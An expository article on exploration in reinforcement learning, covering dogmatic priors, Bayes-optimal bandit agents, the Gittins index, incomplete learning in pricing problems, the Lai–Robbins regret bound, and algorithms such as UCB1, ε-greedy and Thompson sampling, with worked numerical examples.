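# Dogmatic priors and exploration in reinforcement learning

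## What an agent must learn, and why learning costs reward

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with learning to act by trial and error. A program, called an agent, acts in an environment it does not fully know and receives a number, the reward, that measures how well it is doing. It isn't told which action was right, so it has to try an action to learn what that action is worth, and meanwhile it forgoes the best action it already knows. An agent that starts out expecting little reward from an action may therefore never take it, and never learn whether that expectation was right. The extreme case is the dogmatic prior, a starting belief that Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter constructed in 2015. Under this prior, an agent that reasons without error keeps to an arbitrary course of action because it expects any departure to go badly.

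### The loop and its vocabulary

Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, describes the setting in its most general form. At every time step, the agent chooses an action and receives an observation and a reward. For example, a cleaning robot turns left, its camera shows a carpet, and its reward is the amount of dirt it picks up. The history is the sequence of all actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy is a rule that gives the next action for every history. A simple example is "turn round after hitting a wall".

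The agent aims for a large total reward over time, with later rewards usually counting for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so at γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives two purposes for the factor, which are to keep an endless sum finite and to favour reward that comes soon. The factor can also be interpreted as the probability that the interaction continues for another step. It sets an effective horizon of roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, or 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. The value of a policy is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from following it. For example, a constant reward of 0.5 per step has a value of 0.5/(1 − γ), or 5 at γ = 0.9.

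Environments differ in whether an agent's actions change them. In a bandit, named after the slot machine, the agent repeatedly chooses among options, or "arms", with unknown average rewards, and its choices don't change the arms. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, gives the example of a news site that picks a headline for each visitor and earns 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. A Markov decision process (MDP) also has states, and the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state and reward. The cleaning robot's state might be its position and battery charge, and a long trip on a low battery can leave it stranded. Leike counts such traps, from which an agent cannot recover, among the costs of exploration, along with the reward the agent gives up. The rest of this section leaves out traps because the difficulty arises even when every step is reversible.

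A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the environments it might be in, and uses Bayes' rule to update it to a posterior as evidence comes in. Suppose the site's prior for a new headline makes every click rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. After w visitors click and l don't, the estimated click rate is (w + 1)/(w + l + 2). This estimate is one half before any visitor has seen the headline and one third after a single visitor has ignored it.

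Regret is the reward an agent loses compared with always acting optimally in the true environment. If a site keeps showing a headline with a click rate of 6% while another would draw 10%, its expected regret after a thousand visitors is 40 clicks. An agent that has to learn can't avoid some regret, but with good bandit algorithms it grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

### Two ways of using a belief

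A greedy agent always takes the action with the best current estimate and places no value on information. A Bayes-optimal agent maximises expected discounted reward under its prior, accounting for how its beliefs will change. The standard method, which Murphy describes, is to include the agent's belief in the state. Pulling an arm then yields a reward and also moves the agent to a new belief, which may help it choose better later.

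Such an agent explores without any added curiosity. As *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains, it picks actions partly for the information they give, because it can use that information to get more reward later. *Why wait?* (2026) describes this as an investment, in which the agent accepts an expected loss now in return for better choices later. According to *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023), optimal exploration reduces only the uncertainty whose removal raises future returns. For example, if a site's present headline draws 10% and the agent is sure that a new one would draw between 2% and 5%, it has no reason to find out the exact figure, because no answer would change which headline it shows.

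Hirling, Nicoletti and Celani (2025), in *Information-directed sampling for bandits*, computed the difference for a pair of coins. Depending on a hidden state, one coin wins with probability 0.55 or 0.45, and the other with probability 0.3 or 0.7. Tossing the second coin gives the player far more information about the hidden state. The optimal player therefore chooses it even under some beliefs that make the first coin more likely to win the next toss. The range of such beliefs widens as γ rises, because a longer horizon leaves more time to use the information.

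Calculations like this are rarely possible. Finding the exact Bayes-optimal policy is intractable even for tiny state spaces, as *Better Optimism By Bayes* (2014) notes, so the Bayes-optimal agent is mostly a standard for judging real programs. In the simplest case, however, the whole problem can be written in a few lines.

### When is a trial worth its price?

Suppose a known option gives a reward of s per step, with s between 0 and 1. With probability p, an untested option gives 1 at every step, and otherwise it gives 0 at every step. One trial shows the agent which is true, and the agent can switch back to the known option without penalty.

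If the agent stays with the known option forever, it gets s/(1 − γ). If it tries the other one, there are two outcomes:

- With probability p the option is good. The agent keeps it and gets 1/(1 − γ).
- With probability 1 − p the option is bad. The agent gets 0 for one step and then returns to the known option, which from one step away is worth γs/(1 − γ).

Trying is therefore worthwhile when

p/(1 − γ) + (1 − p)γs/(1 − γ) > s/(1 − γ).

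Multiplying through by 1 − γ leaves p + (1 − p)γs > s. Collecting the terms in p gives p(1 − γs) > s(1 − γ), and so

**p > s(1 − γ)/(1 − γs).**

Delaying a trial does not help the agent. Another step with the known option leaves it with the same belief and the same choice, so it should make any worthwhile trial immediately.

With s = 0.5, the Bayes-optimal agent's threshold for p is about 0.091 at γ = 0.9 and 0.0099 at γ = 0.99. The greedy agent compares only the next step's expected rewards, p and s, so it tries the new option only if p > 0.5, whatever the value of γ. If p = 0.2 and γ = 0.9, staying is worth 5 and trying is worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4.5 = 5.6, so only the Bayes-optimal agent tries the new option. If p = 0.05, trying is worth only 4.775, so both agents stay.

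It may be easier to see why the numbers are so low by looking at what is at stake. A failed trial costs one step's pay, 0.5. A successful one adds 0.5 to every later step as well as to the present one, which at γ = 0.9 comes to 5. Risking 0.5 to win 5 makes sense at any odds better than one to ten, that is, at any p above 1/11. The threshold rises with the quality of what the agent already has:

| Known option pays | Greedy agent tries above | Bayes-optimal, γ = 0.9 | Bayes-optimal, γ = 0.99 | Bayes-optimal, γ = 0.999 |
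|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.011 | 0.0011 | 0.00011 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.091 | 0.0099 | 0.0010 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.083 | 0.0089 |

One trial seldom settles anything in practice. Renault, Solan and Vieille (2025), in *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs*, give the threshold for a good option that pays off only now and then, with probability λ at each trial, while a bad one never pays. If c is the reward a trial forgoes and g is the average net gain per step from a good option, the agent should try when

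p > c(1 − γ)/[c(1 − γ) + g(1 − γ(1 − λ))].

Setting λ = 1, c = s and g = 1 − s recovers the formula above. Suppose instead that the good option gives a reward of 10 in one step out of ten, on average, so that its mean is still 1. With s = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the threshold rises from 0.091 to about 0.34. Exploration loses more reward when evidence arrives slowly, so a much less pessimistic prior is enough to stop it.

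As an agent becomes more patient, the threshold falls roughly in proportion to the length of its horizon, but it never reaches zero. For every γ below 1 and every s above 0, some values of p are too small to justify a trial, and a prior can always include one of them.

A general result in *On the Optimal Amount of Experimentation in Sequential Decision Problems* (Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille, 2009) is consistent with this. It bounds the total immediate reward that an optimal agent gives up over its lifetime by not taking the action that currently looks best. Whatever the prior, the expected total is at most γ/(1 − γ) times the gap between the expected highest and lowest rewards. This bound is larger for more patient agents but always finite. For rewards between 0 and 1, it is at most 9 when γ = 0.9 and 99 when γ = 0.99. The bound holds because the agent could always settle permanently on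 the action that looks best now, so each sacrifice must raise the reward it can expect later, and that expected reward has a ceiling.

### Why the belief stays where it began

In the earlier example, the agent with p = 0.05 and γ = 0.9 takes the known option and receives 0.5, as it expected. Bayes' rule reweights each hypothesis by the probability it assigned to the observed outcome. Both hypotheses about the untested option assigned this outcome probability 1, so their weights do not change. At the next step the agent has the same belief and faces the same threshold, so it takes the same action, and p is still 0.05 after a million steps.

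The same thing happens in richer models. In *Bandit problems with Levy payoff processes* (2009), rewards arrive in continuous time, and a decision maker whose prior is at or below the cut-off always chooses the safe arm. The paper explicitly allows the prior to be incorrect.

Suppose the untested option in fact gives a reward of 1. The agent then loses 0.5 at every step, so its regret is 500 after a thousand steps and 5,000 after ten thousand. Judged by its own prior, it has made no mistake. As Murphy's comparison of the two standards shows, Bayes-optimality averages over environments, weighted by the prior, while regret is measured only in the real environment. The agent does as well as any agent could on average under its prior, but if the prior's weights are badly off, its regret can still be large.

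An agent that overestimates an option soon corrects its mistake. If it gives a bad option a 90% chance of being good, it will try it, receive 0 and go back, having lost half a unit of reward. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) studies this asymmetry, known as the hot stove effect: learners who pursue what they rate highly and avoid what they rate poorly correct their overestimates but not their underestimates. Denrell proves that the negative bias remains even when learners only sample a seemingly inferior option less often, rather than avoiding it, and that most Bayesian learners also end up underestimating an option's expected value.

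All this holds only when the familiar action gives no information about the unfamiliar one. Hirling and colleagues also consider a symmetric pair of coins, where one coin is good exactly when the other is bad. Every toss of either coin is then evidence about both, so a player who never tosses the second coin still learns what it is worth. In the worked example, the familiar coin is already known to be fair, so the player learns nothing from its tosses. Nor can an agent learn from familiar actions when the results of an unfamiliar action can be observed only by taking it.

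A learner who only predicts is much better off, because the evidence arrives whatever the learner believes. Suppose someone watching a stranger toss a coin gives a 5% chance to the hypothesis that it lands heads 70% of the time and a 95% chance to the hypothesis that it lands heads 30% of the time. Four more heads than tails are enough to raise the probability of the unlikely hypothesis above one half, which takes about ten tosses on average if that hypothesis is true. Slivkins's example of full feedback falls between watching and acting. An investor buys one stock each morning but sees in the evening how all of them have moved, and so gets daily evidence even about a stock they wrongly avoid.

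Leike's thesis therefore covers passive prediction first, as a separate topic, and uses the results to show how an agent can learn the value of its own policy. The agent in the worked example has learned this value. It expects and gets 0.5 at every step, but its perfect forecasts give it no information about the option it hasn't taken.

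## 1933 to 1991: optimal decision makers that stop experimenting

Even a decision maker who doesn't start out pessimistic can give up on a good option too early. Rothschild (1974) showed in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* that a seller who experiments optimally may settle permanently on the worse of two prices. This result and the economic theory that followed it grew out of a problem in medical statistics.

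### From medical trials to bandits

In 1933 William R. Thompson, a biostatistician at Yale University, considered how to divide patients between two treatments with unknown success rates. The standard experiment gives each treatment to half of the patients and compares the results at the end, so half of them get the worse treatment even if early results clearly favor the other one. Thompson argued that even a few results could guide the choice for the next patient. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (Jacko, 2019) identifies this as the first statement of the bandit problem. Thompson's rule for making the choice, now called Thompson sampling, became a standard algorithm only much later.

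The mathematician Herbert Robbins posed the problem again in 1952, apparently without knowing of Thompson's work. Thompson started with a prior over the success rates, whereas Robbins looked for rules that would do well whatever the rates were. One of Robbins's rules was to stay with a treatment after a success and switch after a failure. If the two treatments succeed 90% and 70% of the time, a run on the better one lasts ten patients on average and a run on the worse one lasts 3.3, so a quarter of all patients get the worse treatment, however long the trial goes on.

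Robbins recognised that the rule learns completely, meaning that the results of an unlimited run identify the better arm with certainty, but that it makes no use of this knowledge. Any rule that learns completely has to try every arm infinitely often. Learning is incomplete if, with positive probability, the agent chooses the best arm only finitely often.

In 1956 Richard Bellman gave the bandit problem the form that economists later adopted, with a prior, an infinite horizon and a discount factor. In his version the agent already knows the success rate of one arm. The general problem was notoriously hard. The mathematician Peter Whittle later said that trying to solve it had exhausted Allied analysts during the Second World War.

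### The Gittins index

John Gittins and David Jones published a solution to the discounted problem in 1974. They found that a Bayes-optimal agent can score each arm separately and always play the arm with the highest score. The score, now known as the Gittins index, depends only on the discount factor and on the agent's beliefs about that one arm. Weber, in *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem*, gives the formula:

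**G = max over τ of E[r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(τ−1)·r_(τ−1)] / E[1 + γ + … + γ^(τ−1)]**

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the arm's successive rewards, and τ is a stopping rule that requires at least one pull and uses only the results so far. The numerator is the expected discounted reward up to the stopping time, and the denominator is the expected discounted time spent. The index is the best average reward per step that the agent can get from the arm when it is free to stop playing it.

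This freedom is why the index of an uncertain arm exceeds its mean. Stopping after one pull gives a ratio equal to the mean, so the index can't be lower. A rule that stops after bad results and continues after good ones does better, because it makes most of its pulls when the arm is good.

The untested option from the previous section, which gives 1 forever with probability p and otherwise 0 forever, shows the size of the effect. The best rule is to stop if the first reward is 0 and otherwise continue forever, which makes the index p/[p + (1 − p)(1 − γ)]. With p = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, the index is 0.345, almost seven times the mean but still below the known option's 0.5. Setting the index equal to the known reward s and solving for p gives the earlier threshold.

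Weber explains why playing the highest index is optimal by imagining a gambler who pays a fee for each pull and may stop at any time. An arm's index is the highest fee at which the gambler can break even on average. Whenever the gambler would otherwise quit an arm, its fee drops by just enough to keep the game fair. The expected reward then can't exceed the expected fees, however the gambler plays. Each arm's fee can only fall over time, so the discounted total of fees is largest if the gambler always plays the arm with the highest current fee. This strategy also breaks even on average, so its expected reward equals the largest possible expected total of fees, and no other strategy can beat it.

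### What a pessimistic prior does to the index

For an arm that gives 1 or 0 with an unknown success rate, the usual prior is a Beta(a, b) distribution, which has mean a/(a + b). Each success adds one to a, and each failure adds one to b. Beta(1, 1) is the uniform prior, under which every success rate is equally likely.

Edwards (2019), in *Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits*, computes the index by comparing the arm with a safe option that always gives λ. Writing m for the mean a/(a + b), the advantage of having the arm available is

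V(a, b) = max{0, m − λ + γ[m·V(a + 1, b) + (1 − m)·V(a, b + 1)]}.

The program works backwards from a distant step, where it assumes that learning has ended. If V is positive, λ was too low, and if V is 0, λ was high enough. Repeatedly halving the range of possible λ values then gives the index.

Katehakis and Derman (1985), in *Computing Optimal Sequential Allocation Rules In Clinical Trials*, published tables of the index multiplied by 1/(1 − γ). Converted back to reward per step, some of their values are:

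| Prior | Mean | Index, γ = 0.5 | Index, γ = 0.75 | Index, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), uniform | 0.500 | 0.559 | 0.621 | 0.703 |
| Beta(10, 10) | 0.500 | 0.509 | 0.519 | 0.537 |
| Beta(1, 5) | 0.167 | 0.184 | 0.207 | 0.249 |
| Beta(1, 10) | 0.091 | 0.097 | 0.107 | 0.127 |

The first two rows have the same mean, but Beta(10, 10) reflects much more evidence, so the agent has less to learn and the index is closer to the mean. An option with a lower mean can therefore have a higher index if the agent has less evidence about it. Suppose an agent with uniform priors has seen one success in three trials of drug A and five successes in eleven trials of drug B. The means are 0.40 for A and 0.46 for B, but in Weber's table for γ = 0.9 the indices are 0.5163 and 0.5156, so the agent should give the next patient drug A.

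In the last row, an agent with the pessimistic prior Beta(1, 10) and γ = 0.9 never tries the arm if a known option gives a reward of 0.2, while an agent with a uniform prior tries it unless the known reward is more than 0.703. The pessimistic prior lowers both the estimated reward and the bonus for exploring, which falls from 0.203 to 0.036. The bonus shrinks because the Bayes-optimal agent calculates the value of information from its own prior, so a prior that makes a good arm unlikely also makes exploring seem hardly worthwhile.

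Increasing the discount factor γ raises an arm's index, but slowly if the prior is confident. Russo (2019), in *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices*, proves that for arms with normally distributed rewards, the index approaches the γ-quantile of the posterior distribution of the arm's mean as γ approaches 1. At γ = 0.99, the agent believes the arm's mean has a 1% chance of exceeding this quantile. If the agent's estimate for an arm is five standard deviations below the mean reward of a known option, it gives the arm a chance of about one in 3.5 million of being better. By this approximation, the agent needs an effective horizon of millions of steps before a single trial is worthwhile.

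### Why an optimal seller can keep the worse price

Rothschild treated a seller's choice between two prices as a bandit problem, in which each price is an arm and each customer either buys or doesn't. The seller doesn't know the probability of a sale at either price and wants to maximise discounted profit. The Gittins index gives a short explanation of why this seller can settle on the worse price.

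Bellman's version, with one known arm, is the easiest to follow. Suppose the seller knows that the usual price brings in 0.6 per customer on average. A new price would bring in 1 from each customer who buys, but the seller has no idea how many will, and so has a uniform prior. In fact 80% would buy, so the new price is better by 0.2 per customer. With γ = 0.9, the following can happen:

1. The index of the new price is 0.703, which is more than 0.6, so the seller tries it.
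2. The first customer refuses, which has a probability of 0.2. The belief becomes Beta(1, 2), and the index falls to 0.500.
3. The seller goes back to the usual price, which now has the higher index.
4. Sales at the usual price leave the new one's index at 0.500, so the seller never tries it again.

The probability of a permanent mistake is therefore at least 20%. The total is a little higher, because a sale followed by two refusals also lowers the index below 0.6. A more patient seller would continue after the first refusal, which would make the mistake rarer but still possible. Each further refusal lowers the index towards 0, so at any γ below 1 some finite run of refusals ends the trial. If it took five refusals, the probability of this run would be 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,000.

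If both prices are unknown, the argument has two parts. First, the seller must eventually stop using one of them. If the seller used both forever, the seller's estimates would approach the true averages, and so would the indices, because nothing would be left to learn. The worse price would then have the lower index, and the seller would stop using it.

Second, the price the seller stops charging can be the better one. Early customers at the better price may refuse often enough to push its index below the true average revenue of the worse price. Sales at the worse price may then stay close enough to their average that the worse price's index never falls that low. Both events have positive probability, and if both occur, the seller never returns to the better price. Two shops with identical customers can therefore settle on different prices, although both have experimented optimally.

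The same belief can come from bad luck or from a prior. A seller with a uniform prior reaches Beta(1, 10) after nine refusals in a row, which has a chance of about one in two million if 80% of customers would buy. A seller whose prior is Beta(1, 10) is certain to hold that belief from the start. Both sellers would act identically once they hold it.

In 1992, Jeffrey Banks and Rangarajan Sundaram extended the result to rewards with general distributions, for priors over finitely many possibilities. *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation* (Brezzi and Lai, 2000) then gave a simple proof for discounted bandits with many arms that covers both earlier results. A seller can learn even less when buyers think ahead. *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers* shows that when a buyer's response to one price can influence later prices, it is often optimal for the seller to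 post prices that reveal nothing useful.

### A price that carries no information

Rothschild's seller chooses from a finite list of prices, so each experiment has a minimum cost. In 1984 the economist Andrew McLennan showed that a seller who can choose any price may also never learn the truth, even though this seller could run many small experiments, such as changing the price by a single cent, and learn a little from each while losing almost nothing.

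McLennan's seller knows that demand follows one of two straight-line curves, but not which one. *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) gives a numerical example. Under curve A, a customer buys at price p with probability 1.4 − 0.9p, and under curve B with probability 0.8 − 0.3p. The best price is 0.78 under A and 1.33 under B. The curves cross at a price of 1, where half the customers buy under either curve. Neither a sale nor a refusal at this price changes the seller's belief, because each is equally likely under both curves.

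Harrison and colleagues study a greedy seller, who always sets the price with the highest expected profit from the next customer. If this seller gives curve B a probability of 2/3, that price is exactly 1, and learning stops. A seller who starts from another belief can still end up at 2/3. As the belief approaches 2/3, the price approaches 1 and the seller learns less from each sale. Harrison and colleagues prove that the belief can never jump from one side of 2/3 to the other.

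Under Bayes' rule, an agent's expected future belief equals its present one, and this determines the probability of getting stuck. If a seller initially gives B a probability of 0.5, that belief can end only at 0 or at 2/3, where the seller is stuck. The average of the two end points, weighted by their probabilities, must be 0.5, so the seller assigns a probability of 0.75 to ending at 2/3. If B is true, the belief can't end at 0, so the seller always gets stuck. If A is true, the seller gets stuck half the time.

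Once stuck, the seller earns 0.5 per customer indefinitely. The best price would earn 0.544 under A or 0.533 under B, so the seller loses 8% or 6% of the possible earnings. In simulations by Harrison and colleagues, the average loss grew in proportion to the number of customers. After 500 customers, it equaled what a seller who knew the demand curve would earn from about 27 customers.

This outcome depends on the shape of the demand curves. In a second example, where the curves are S-shaped, the greedy price jumps from 0.87 to 3.12 as the belief changes, so it skips the uninformative price of 0.95. The seller then learns the truth exponentially fast, and the loss levels off at about four customers' worth of profit.

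Where learning does stop, a small change to the greedy policy restarts it. Harrison and colleagues tried banning all prices within 0.2 of the uninformative one, and the average loss stayed at about seven customers' worth of profit, even over 10,000 customers. Another version charged a test price of 0.5 whenever the belief came within 0.3 of the critical value, and lost about four customers' worth of profit over 2,000 customers. Both changes require knowing in advance which price is uninformative, which is easy to work out when there are only two candidate curves.

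McLennan showed that even an optimal seller can fail to learn, which is a stronger result than showing it for a greedy seller, whose failure is perhaps unsurprising. As *Some People Never Learn, Rationally* (Loertscher and McLennan, 2012) restates it, in some examples the optimal policy has the same barrier for every discount factor from 0 up to some positive limit.

The reason is that making a small experiment even smaller reduces its cost and its benefit in the same proportion. At the critical belief, the uninformative price is also the most profitable one for the next customer, so a small change in price loses an amount proportional to the square of the change. The value of the information is also proportional to the square, so halving the change divides both by four. Whether the experiment is worthwhile therefore depends on how much weight the seller puts on future profits.

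David Easley and Nicholas Kiefer (1988) extended the question beyond pricing to a decision maker with a general set of possible actions. Beliefs always converge in this setting, and they can converge to something other than the truth only if the optimal action gives no reason to revise them. Philippe Aghion, Patrick Bolton, Christopher Harris and Bruno Jullien (1991), who also looked beyond pricing, asked whether the decision maker eventually gets the highest possible payoff, which may not require learning everything about the environment. They found that this depends on local properties of the payoff function, such as its smoothness, and on whether payoffs are noisy.

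In a later version of their paper, Loertscher and McLennan (2020) found a mechanism they call a stochastic ratchet, which doesn't need an impassable barrier and works with more than two hypotheses. Near the critical belief, the chosen action is nearly uninformative, so each observation changes the belief by an amount roughly proportional to its distance from the critical value. If each observation multiplies this distance by 1/2 or 3/2 with equal probability, the average distance stays the same, but one observation of each kind multiplies the actual distance by 3/4, and ten of each multiply it by about 0.06. Most sequences of observations therefore move the belief towards the critical value.

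Loertscher and McLennan prove that, under smoothness conditions, if greedy behaviour can fall into such a trap, so can optimal behaviour with a small enough positive discount factor γ. Their result doesn't extend to γ close to 1, where an almost uninformative action is generally a poor choice. In McLennan's example, the optimal price then jumps across the uninformative price, as the greedy price does with the S-shaped curves. A γ close enough to 1 therefore removes the trap from this pricing problem, but no γ below 1 removes it from Rothschild's bandit.

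### Learning without discounting

Optimal play does not always lead to incomplete learning. The Gittins index rule does so only with discounting, so Jacko lists the unqualified claim among myths about bandits. The counterexample comes from Frank Kelly, who worked out in 1981 what happens to the index rule for arms with rewards of 1 or 0 as γ approaches 1. Under a technical condition on the priors, the agent in this limit plays the arm with the fewest failures so far and breaks ties in favour of the arm with the most successes.

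This rule learns completely. As long as every arm sometimes fails, the arm in use eventually has more failures than the others, and the agent has to switch. The agent therefore never abandons an arm permanently, however badly that arm starts.

Complete learning is a poor measure of success on its own. Under the limiting rule, the numbers of failures on the two arms stay almost equal, so with success rates of 90% and 70% the agent plays the better arm about three times as often as the worse one. Robbins's rule of switching arms after each failure gives the same split, and Kelly noted how similar the two rules are. The agent averages 0.05 fewer successes per step than if it always played the better arm, and this loss continues indefinitely, even after the evidence has become overwhelming. Without discounting, a finite delay in settling on the better arm does not lower the long-run average,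 so an agent following the limiting rule has no reason to stop gathering information.

Kelly also described how an optimal agent with discounting behaves over time. It starts by playing the arm with the fewest failures, gradually moves away from this rule, and finally plays a single arm forever. As γ approaches 1, the first stage lasts longer and the final choice comes later. Kelly's limit is compatible with Rothschild's theorem because at every γ below 1 the agent eventually settles on one arm, which may be the wrong one, but an agent with a higher γ collects more evidence first.

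The expected loss from wrong commitments can be small if the prior is reasonable. Jacko computed the optimal design for trials with a fixed number of patients, no discounting and uniform priors on both treatments. In a trial with 3,000 patients, the design produces, on average, only about five fewer successes than giving everyone the better treatment. This average is taken over the prior, so an agent whose prior is badly wrong could lose more.

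Discounting isn't sufficient for incomplete learning either. In 1956 Bradt, Johnson and Karlin studied an agent who knows the success rates of two arms but not which arm has which rate. Every pull of either arm is then evidence about both, as with the symmetric coins of the previous section. Harrison and colleagues prove that, with two hypotheses, beliefs converge to the truth exponentially fast under any policy that chooses only actions for which the hypotheses' predictions differ by at least some fixed amount. Both arms meet that condition here, so even a completely impatient agent learns which arm is better.

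## 1985 to 2010: how much exploration is needed in bandits and Markov decision processes

Robbins's successors kept his aim of doing well whatever the arms' true payoffs are, and they weighted early and late rewards equally. Jacko says this school puts identifying the better arm ahead of everything else, whereas the Bayesian schools trade it off against reward. An agent needs surprisingly little exploration to meet this stricter standard.

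### The Lai–Robbins bound

A rule that always plays arm 1 has no regret at all when arm 1 is the best, so no useful lower bound can cover every rule. Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, therefore considered only rules that do reasonably well everywhere. In every possible environment, the regret of such a rule must eventually grow more slowly than any power of the number of rounds n, even n^0.01. For all these rules they proved that

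**lim inf R(n)/ln n ≥ Σ (μ\* − μⱼ)/KL(j, \*)**

Here R(n) is the expected regret after n rounds, μ\* is the mean of the best arm, and the sum runs over the worse arms j. "Lim inf" means that the ratio on the left can't stay below the right-hand side in the long run. KL(j, \*) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the rewards of arm j and those of the best arm. It measures how quickly rewards from arm j reveal that they don't come from an arm as good as the best one. For arms that succeed with probabilities p and q, it is

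KL = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)].

The bound follows from a lower limit on the number of plays. Each worse arm needs about ln n/KL of them.

The proof compares the true environment with a slightly altered one. For the two treatments from the previous section, A with a success rate of 90% and B with 70%, the divergence is 0.154.

1. Imagine a second environment in which A is unchanged but B succeeds slightly more than 90% of the time. B is now the better treatment.
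2. Only patients who get B can reveal which environment is real. After m such patients, the results are typically about e^(0.154m) times as probable in the true environment as in the altered one.
3. Suppose that in the true environment the agent gives B to only half of ln n/0.154 patients. The factor is then √n, so the same course of events has a probability of roughly 1/√n in the altered environment.
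4. In the altered environment, an agent that neglects B loses an amount proportional to n. Multiplied by the probability 1/√n, this gives an expected regret proportional to √n, which breaks the condition that regret must grow more slowly than any power of n.

The same contradiction arises for any fixed fraction below one, so the agent must give B to at least about ln n/0.154 patients. *Explore First, Exploit Next* (Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz, 2016) reduced this argument to one inequality. Let Z be any quantity between 0 and 1 that depends only on the history, such as the share of patients who got B. The average of Z can differ between two environments only if the agent gathers enough evidence to tell them apart. If each arm's expected number of plays is multiplied by that arm's divergence between the environments, the sum over all arms is at least the divergence between the two averages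 of Z.

For the two treatments, the bound is 6.5 ln n patients on the worse one. That is about 60 patients in a trial of 10,000 and 90 in a trial of a million, which means about 12 and 18 fewer successes than if every patient had received the better treatment. Robbins's rule of switching after each failure gives the worse treatment to a quarter of the patients, or 2,500 and 250,000 in these trials.

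Arms that are harder to tell apart need more plays. For headlines with click rates of 6% and 10%, the divergence is only 0.0102, so a site has to show the worse one about 98 ln n times, or 900 times for 10,000 visitors. For 1,000 visitors, the formula gives 675, which can't be a true minimum because choosing at random would show the worse headline only about 500 times. The formula describes the long run. Garivier and colleagues prove that regret grows almost linearly at first and becomes logarithmic only once the agent knows the arms well. In their simulation of six arms with success rates between 0.5% and 5%, the regret of a good algorithm stayed below the Lai–Robbins curve except over extremely long runs.

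Since ln n has no upper limit, an agent covered by the theorem tries every arm infinitely often, at ever longer intervals. The theorem does not cover Rothschild's seller, who can abandon the better price for good and whose regret then grows linearly.

Reliable prior knowledge can remove the need to keep exploring. Bubeck, Perchet and Rigollet (2013) studied the same kind of case as Bradt, Johnson and Karlin, in which the agent knows both means but not which arm has which. They give an algorithm whose regret is at most Δ + 16/Δ, where Δ is the gap between the means. For the two treatments, this bound is about 80 lost successes, however long the trial lasts. The agent's knowledge rules out the altered environment on which Lai and Robbins's argument depends.

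### Algorithms with logarithmic regret

Lai and Robbins also described rules that attain their bound, but the necessary computations were generally hard. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, gave a much simpler rule, UCB1, for rewards between 0 and 1. The letters stand for "upper confidence bound". The agent plays every arm once, and from then on it plays the arm with the highest index

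**x̄ⱼ + √(2 ln n/nⱼ)**

where x̄ⱼ is the average reward from arm j so far, nⱼ is the number of times the agent has played it, and n is the total number of plays. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. Its size makes it very unlikely that the arm's true mean is above the index, so the agent scores each arm by a high but still plausible value. This is optimism in the technical sense. If a high score is justified, the agent gains by playing the arm. If it isn't, the disappointing rewards soon lower the score.

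*Bandit theory part I* (2016) shows in a few lines why the regret is logarithmic. With high probability, the index of the best arm stays above its true mean μ\*. Once the agent has played a worse arm about 8 ln n/Δ² times, that arm's index is below μ\*, so the agent prefers the best arm. Auer and colleagues prove that, after any number n of plays, regret is at most 8 Σ (ln n)/Δⱼ + (1 + π²/3) Σ Δⱼ. For the two treatments and 10,000 patients, this bound is 369 lost successes, about thirty times the Lai–Robbins figure. A more complicated version, UCB2, brings the number of plays of a worse arm arbitrarily close to ln n/(2Δ²), which here is about twice the minimum.

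UCB1 has no prior, so no initial belief can keep it away from an arm. The seller in the earlier example earns 0.6 per customer at the usual price and gives up on a new price after one refusal. A UCB1 seller would try the new price again at once, because its index after two customers is 0 + √(2 ln 2) = 1.18, which is above 0.6. After 20 refusals and no sale, the UCB1 seller returns to the new price once the total number of customers passes 37, and after 50 refusals, once it passes about 8,100. The wait grows exponentially with the number of refusals but is always finite.

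An even simpler method, ε-greedy, takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the best average so far. If ε is constant, regret grows linearly. With ε = 0.1 and the two treatments, random choices alone give 5% of patients the worse treatment, which means 100 fewer successes per 10,000 patients. These losses continue long after it is clear which treatment is better.

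Auer and colleagues let ε fall in proportion to 1/n instead. They set ε = cK/(d²n), or 1 if that is smaller, where K is the number of arms, c is a constant greater than 5, and d is a number no larger than the gap between the best and second-best arms. For two treatments and d = 0.2, the agent chooses at random for about the first 250 patients. After 10,000 patients, it still chooses at random 2.5% of the time. The sum of 1/n over all rounds is infinite, so random choices alone make the agent keep returning to every arm forever. If ε fell like 1/n², the expected number of random choices would be finite, and an unlucky agent could permanently stop choosing the best arm.

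Choosing d is difficult because the agent doesn't know the gap. In experiments with seven sets of arms and 100,000 plays each, a well-tuned version of ε-greedy almost always did best, but its performance dropped quickly when the tuning was wrong. With too little exploration, regret grew linearly. A variant of UCB1 that estimates each arm's variance did about as well in most cases without such tuning, although Auer and colleagues could not prove a regret bound for it.

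Thompson's 1933 method explores by sampling from the posterior. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes the version for arms that either succeed or fail. For each arm, the agent draws a success rate from the distribution Beta(S + 1, F + 1), where S and F are the numbers of past successes and failures for that arm. It plays the arm with the highest draw and updates that arm's counts. The probability that it plays an arm therefore equals the posterior probability that the arm is best.

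After one refusal, the seller in the example has the belief Beta(1, 2) and draws a success rate above 0.6 with probability 0.4², or 16%. The seller therefore tries the new price again after about six customers on average.

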